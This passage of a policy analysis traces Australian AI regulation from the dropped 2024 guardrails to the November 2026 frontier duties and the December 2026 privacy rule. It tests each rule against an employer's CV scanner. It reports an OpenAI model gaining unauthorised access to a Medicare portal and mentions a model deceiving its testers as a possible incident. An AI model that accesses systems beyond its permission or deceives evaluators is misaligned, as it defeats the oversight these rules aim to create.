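The commission thought the guardrails worked well as voluntary guidance but objected to making them mandatory for three reasons. First, DISR had ignored what existing laws, or new laws not specific to AI, could do. Second, DISR had proposed to treat general-purpose models above an unspecified threshold as inherently high-risk, which could capture common tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. Third, the guardrails regulated processes, such as testing and record-keeping, which do not directly prevent harm and which some sectors already required.

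Two of DISR's three options worked through existing laws, so "ignored" is too strong. But DISR had not first established what those laws lacked in each sector, which made it difficult to say which guardrails would add anything. The commission gave medical devices as an example of duplication. Supporters of an AI Act had an answer to this, since Angus and colleagues, who were among them, accepted that the Act might leave out heavily regulated sectors.

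In 2024, HTI had already made much the same point as the third objection, that following the guardrails would not guarantee safety and breaching them would not always cause harm. It therefore had reservations about letting people sue over a breach alone, and preferred to let those who already had a legal claim cite the breach in support. In its example, a bank refuses a small company credit based on a scoring tool that nobody has tested on small companies. The company could cite the missing test as evidence that the bank had failed in its duty of care. Process rules can therefore help people prove claims under existing law, even if the rules don't prevent every harm.

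The commission's main argument for technology-neutral law relied on an example like the CV scanner. A law against discriminating between job applicants applies whether or not the employer uses software, and it doesn't go out of date when the software changes. A law aimed at AI might leave the same harm unregulated when something else causes it.

Critics argued that existing laws are hard to apply to AI, even when they already prohibit the harm, as with discrimination by software. ADM+S told the commission that AI systems and their supply chains are so complex and opaque that applying any existing law to them is "extremely difficult", and that an overarching law was needed to make the others usable. DISR had described the regulatory system as "not fit for purpose" in the proposals paper, and Angus and colleagues treated this as common ground with the government. The commission came close to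 conceding the point, as its list of gaps that reviews should look for included harms that are already unlawful but for which liability is hard to establish when AI is involved.

The economic evidence was weaker than the commission's confident tone suggested. Its interim estimate that AI would add more than $116 billion to the economy over a decade measured the benefit of AI, not the cost of the guardrails. For the cost of regulation, the commission relied largely on studies of the EU's general privacy law. They found that after the law, European firms reduced their data storage by 26% and technology venture investment fell by 24%, both relative to the United States. But that law applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, while the guardrails would have applied only to high-risk AI. The commission also acknowledged that most of this evidence was short-term.

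There was some Australian evidence that uncertainty about the rules was making companies hesitate. The AIIA described a "wait-and-see" effect, and the accounting software company MYOB wanted to know the status and likely timing of the guardrails. Either enacting or dropping the proposal would end that uncertainty. Montu, a healthcare company worried about overregulation, said that having no clear rules "creates risks of its own".

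The remaining dispute was largely about sequence. HTI wanted a quick review of the gaps and reform of existing laws while work on the guardrails continued. The commission replied that without the results of those reviews, it would be unclear how the guardrails would fit with other laws. Doing the reviews first is reasonable, provided that they are finished.

### Less than option 1

The plan resembles option 1, the sector-by-sector approach. Existing regulators stay in charge, and the government listed reviews of consumer law, copyright, healthcare and medical device software. The medical device review came closest to option 1, because the regulator compared its rules with the proposed guardrails. The regulator found its legislation "largely appropriate" and planned to consult further on refinements. The consumer law review found that people buying AI products had the same protections as other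 consumers, and identified only minor points to clarify.

But option 1 would still have made the guardrails binding, and the plan doesn't commit to doing that in any sector. The government promised targeted laws where needed and said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation was necessary. Regulators are to report gaps to a new AI Safety Institute, but there is no deadline for closing them. Eight days after the plan was released, the Productivity Commission was still urging the government to begin the missing reviews immediately.

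For the CV scanner, option 1 might have required the employer to test the software and tell applicants about it. Under the plan, the government was considering reforms to tackle algorithmic bias but had not committed to either duty. Jose quoted Niusha Shafiabady of the Australian Catholic University, who saw "critical gaps in accountability, sovereignty, sustainability, and democratic oversight". On accountability at least, the comparison with option 1 supports her, because the government kept the method of DISR's least ambitious option but dropped the duties it was meant to impose.

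## What took the proposal's place

After the government dropped the guardrails, AI remained subject to existing general and sector-specific laws. The Privacy Act governs how organisations collect, use and protect personal information. Consumer law bans misleading claims and gives buyers, including many businesses, remedies for faulty products. An employer that pays less than A$100,000 for a CV scanner may have a claim against the supplier if the scanner is unfit for purpose. Work health and safety law requires employers to manage risks to their staff, whatever technology they use.

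To these laws the government added a new institute and some guidance for businesses, neither of which binds anyone.

### The AI Safety Institute

In the National AI Plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave the Australian AI Safety Institute the job of monitoring and testing AI and sharing its findings with ministers and regulators. The institute examines "upstream" risks, which come from how developers build and train models, and "downstream" harms to people once a system is in use. According to the Minister for Industry and Innovation's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, it would "support timely actions to address potential risks". Other agencies are responsible for taking those actions. The plan describes no power for the institute to demand access to a model, order changes to it or fine its developer.

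The institute was fully operational by July 2026, assistant minister Andrew Charlton said in remarks reported in Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026). The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* records that the institute had begun testing frontier systems and had set up research partnerships with CSIRO. It had also finished a project with the Gradient Institute on the risks that arise when several AI agents interact. This work is useful, but a rejected job applicant could not take a complaint to the institute. If the institute found a pattern of bias in hiring software, it could tell the regulators, but they could act only under existing laws.

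### Voluntary guidance

The Voluntary AI Safety Standard, released with the proposals paper, also had ten items, and the first nine closely matched the first nine proposed guardrails. The tenth guardrail was conformity assessment, but the standard's tenth item instead asked organisations to consult their stakeholders and work out what they need, paying particular attention to safety, fairness and the inclusion of different groups. A voluntary scheme can include certification, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, but DISR left it out of the standard.

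Under the voluntary item, an employer using the CV scanner might ask older applicants or people with disabilities how automated screening affects them. The mandatory guardrail would have required the software company to demonstrate, before release, that the scanner complied with the other nine guardrails. Consulting widely would not by itself assure the employer of that compliance.

In October 2025, six weeks before the National AI Plan, DISR's National AI Centre replaced the Standard with its Guidance for AI Adoption. The guidance has six practices:

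1. Decide who is accountable.
2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly.
3. Measure and manage risks.
4. Share essential information.
5. Test and monitor.
6. Maintain human control.

Most of the Standard's substance remains, although record-keeping and stakeholder engagement are no longer separate items. The centre also published advice on labelling and watermarking AI-generated content, which overlaps with part of guardrail 6. Businesses can ignore both documents without penalty.

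### The privacy rule of December 2026

One new binding duty takes effect on 10 December 2026. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) traces it to the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024, which Parliament passed a year before the government dropped the guardrails. The duty was therefore not designed to replace them.

The rule applies when an organisation uses a computer program to make, or contribute substantially to, a decision that could significantly affect someone, and the program uses that person's personal information. The organisation must then disclose in its privacy policy the kinds of decisions the program is involved in and the kinds of personal information it uses. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, pointed out that the privacy regulator, the OAIC, reads the rule broadly, and that the rule still covers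 a decision when a human reviews the program's output. An employer whose recruiters check every rating from a CV scanner would probably still have to disclose the scanner.

The privacy rule covers any computer program, even a simple scoring formula, whereas guardrail 6 covered only high-risk AI. Otherwise it requires much less. Guardrail 6 also covered interactions with AI and AI-generated content, while the privacy rule deals only with decisions, and only in general terms. The information appears in the organisation's privacy policy, so an applicant who doesn't read the policy may never learn that software rated their CV. The policy need not explain how the program reached a result or how to challenge one. Most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less are exempt from the Privacy Act.

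### The return to binding rules

In July 2026 the government began planning new AI legislation, at first mostly about data centres. Albanese gave a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July and set up an Office of AI in his own department the same day. In the accompanying release, *AI in Australia's interests*, he promised "Australian Standards for AI". Large data centres would be legally required to underwrite their own new power supply. They would also have to pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, reduce their power use when the grid needed it, and use water efficiently. Artists would keep control over whether companies could train AI on their work. The standards would also cover AI training, but the release contained little about model safety.

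The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page lists two tasks for the office: to design and legislate the standards, and to "unlock AI training in Australia". These may conflict, because strict safety rules could make the second task harder unless companies value the certainty enough to accept them.

On 20 July a group of ministers announced five consumer safety priorities. One was a digital duty of care, a law that would make AI companies build in safety and address potential harm in advance. The others were consultation on further privacy reform, work on AI safety through a forum of government, employers and unions, options for consumer law on matters such as surveillance pricing, and a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*, welcomed the renewed energy but asked whether the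 plan was coherent. The question is reasonable, because four ministers were to lead the five pieces of work and only the duty of care came with a clear commitment to legislate.

A September consultation paper gave more detail on the standards. According to Neely, its first proposals covered data centres of 30 megawatts or more and safety conditions for training frontier AI, including incident reporting. By late November the government had also released draft bills on privacy and the digital duty of care.

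### The Medicare incident and the rapid review

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI first notified the government twelve weeks later, on 10 September, by writing to a public mailbox, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took another five days to tell the national cyber security centre. Albanese said no personal details had been obtained. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the data was aggregated and had since become public, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

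The 2024 guardrails would probably not have made much difference. Conformity assessment would have taken place before a release, but OpenAI described the model as experimental and used for internal training and evaluation. The guardrails would also have required deployers to report incidents only to developers, and here the developer already knew. Under the proposed duty to disclose large training runs, officials might have learned that the model existed, but not what it had done.

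A parliamentary committee on AI, set up in August, wrote to Albanese in October with early advice. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report on safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they gave security agencies early access to them. That condition would not affect models trained overseas. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

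The government had meanwhile commissioned a rapid review of its arrangements for AI cyber breaches. It published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them, Xinhua reported. They included training agency staff and making fewer government systems reachable from the internet. Agencies responsible for national crisis plans were to report by the end of 2026 on how AI could affect the hazards those plans cover.

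The recommendations on new law were more tentative, and accepting them did not commit the government to legislate. The government was to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour (conduct a model's developer did not intend) and of cyber incidents involving AI agents. It was also to examine a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company could commit by failing to take reasonable precautions to stop its models causing harm. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reported the next day that ministers were considering the offence, which would be the first of its kind in the world.

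### Six duties for frontier AI companies

On 10 November Albanese also announced six duties for frontier AI companies. They went further than the review, because the government committed itself to legislating them. The accounts in EconoTimes and by So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, agree on the main content. A company would have to:

1. maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
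2. identify and manage serious risks from its models;
3. allow independent evaluation of its models;
4. notify the government rapidly of incidents;
5. publish and maintain safety and security frameworks, covering governance, risk management and transparency;
6. comply with updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

It is unclear what counts as an incident under the fourth duty. So referred to cybersecurity incidents, while EconoTimes and Xinhua described incidents in general. If a model deceived its testers without breaking into anything, that would be misaligned behaviour under the review's wording, but perhaps not a cybersecurity incident.

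The government was already moving back towards regulation when OpenAI told it about the Medicare breach, having promised binding standards for AI training two months earlier, in July. The breach probably sped up and shaped the duties, which White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, described as the government's response to it.

Since July, the government has aimed to pass the planned AI standards legislation early in 2027. A statement from National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets state and territory leaders, gave the same target. According to So, the duties would form part of that legislation. The target covers the whole package, and the government has not said on what day it will introduce a bill. EconoTimes's report that the government had set no date for introducing the bill is therefore compatible with Mills and Neely's expectation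 of legislation in early 2027.

The parliamentary committee delivered its final report in November, with more than 40 recommendations. They included an AI safety regulator, which Albanese had already announced. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* noted on 24 November that none of the recommendations was yet law.

### Old and new rules compared

| | Ten guardrails (2024) | Frontier duties (November 2026) | Privacy rule (December 2026) |
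|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia | Organisations subject to the Privacy Act |
| What triggers a duty | A high-risk use, or a general-purpose model | Developing the most advanced models | Using a program to make, or substantially help make, a decision that could significantly affect someone |
| What they must do | Ten duties, from accountability to conformity assessment | Six duties, including incident reports and independent evaluation | Disclose the practice in a privacy policy |
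| Who enforces | Undecided: existing regulators, a new one or both | A new AI safety regulator | The OAIC |
| Status | Dropped | Announced, not yet law | Takes effect on 10 December |

The frontier duties cover far fewer organisations than the guardrails would have, but they are tougher in two ways. Companies would have to report incidents to the government, which no guardrail required. They would also have to let outsiders evaluate their models, whereas DISR had left open the possibility that developers would assess themselves. The duties on risk management, security and published frameworks resemble parts of guardrails 1 to 3. The six November duties address what the models themselves might do. None corresponds to the guardrails on how organisations use AI on people, which covered human oversight, telling people about AI decisions and giving them a way to challenge one.

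The new plan is similar in form to the option the government had rejected, a dedicated law with its own regulator. For the 2024 proposal, DISR never decided which general-purpose models were advanced enough to need special treatment. The new plan has a similar problem, because the government has yet to say how it will decide which developers count as frontier AI companies. Without a threshold or a list, a company slightly behind the leaders would not know whether the duties applied to it.

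Enforcement may also be difficult, because most frontier companies are based overseas. The regulator is to have the power to impose significant penalties, but the government has not specified the amounts. According to So, Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. She wanted to attract training compute to the country. A company with data centres in Australia would have more to lose there, although one that sells to Australian customers already has some reason to comply.

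### The CV scanner under the new rules

No binding rule fully covers any of the ten guardrails for an employer using a CV scanner, but three are partly covered. The December privacy rule covers some of guardrail 6. The Privacy Act also covers some of guardrail 3 by requiring reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and secure, but it does not require the employer to check whether the data behind the scanner represents the people who apply.

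The third partial counterpart is the Sex Discrimination Act, which since December 2022 has required employers to take reasonable and proportionate measures to eliminate sex discrimination at work as far as possible, without waiting for a complaint. If a scanner might favour men, an employer would have good reason to examine it before use, much as guardrail 2 would have required. No federal law imposes the same preventive duty for race, age or disability, although Victoria has a broader one.

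The other seven have no real counterpart:

- Accountability (guardrail 1): the Privacy Act requires procedures for handling personal information, but nobody has to be responsible for the scanner as such.
- Testing and oversight (4 and 5): no general rule requires the employer to monitor the scanner's results or to train recruiters to question its ratings. An employer might do both to avoid a discrimination claim.
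- Challenging outcomes (7): a rejected applicant can complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission about discrimination, but the employer need not offer a way to contest the rating itself.
- Supply chain (8): an employer that finds a fault does not have to tell the software company, unless their contract requires it.
- Records (9): no general rule requires the employer to document how it uses the scanner. Privacy law partly pulls the other way, because organisations must usually destroy or de-identify personal information that they no longer need.
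- Conformity assessment (10): this would have fallen mainly on the software company, and neither company now needs a certificate.

The frontier duties are unlikely to change this. A recruitment software company would not normally develop the most advanced models. If it built the scanner on one of those models, the model's developer would have to manage serious risks, but the government has not said whether these include bias in a customer's hiring software.

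The workplace strand of the July priorities could eventually lead to rules for employers. For now, *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities*, a commentary by the law firm Gadens, advises those using AI to manage staff to watch for the forum's recommendations. The parliamentary committee wanted the government to encourage employers to consult workers before deploying AI tools, which is similar to the tenth item of the old voluntary standard. That might give the recruiters a say in how the employer uses the scanner, but consulting workers would not include job applicants.
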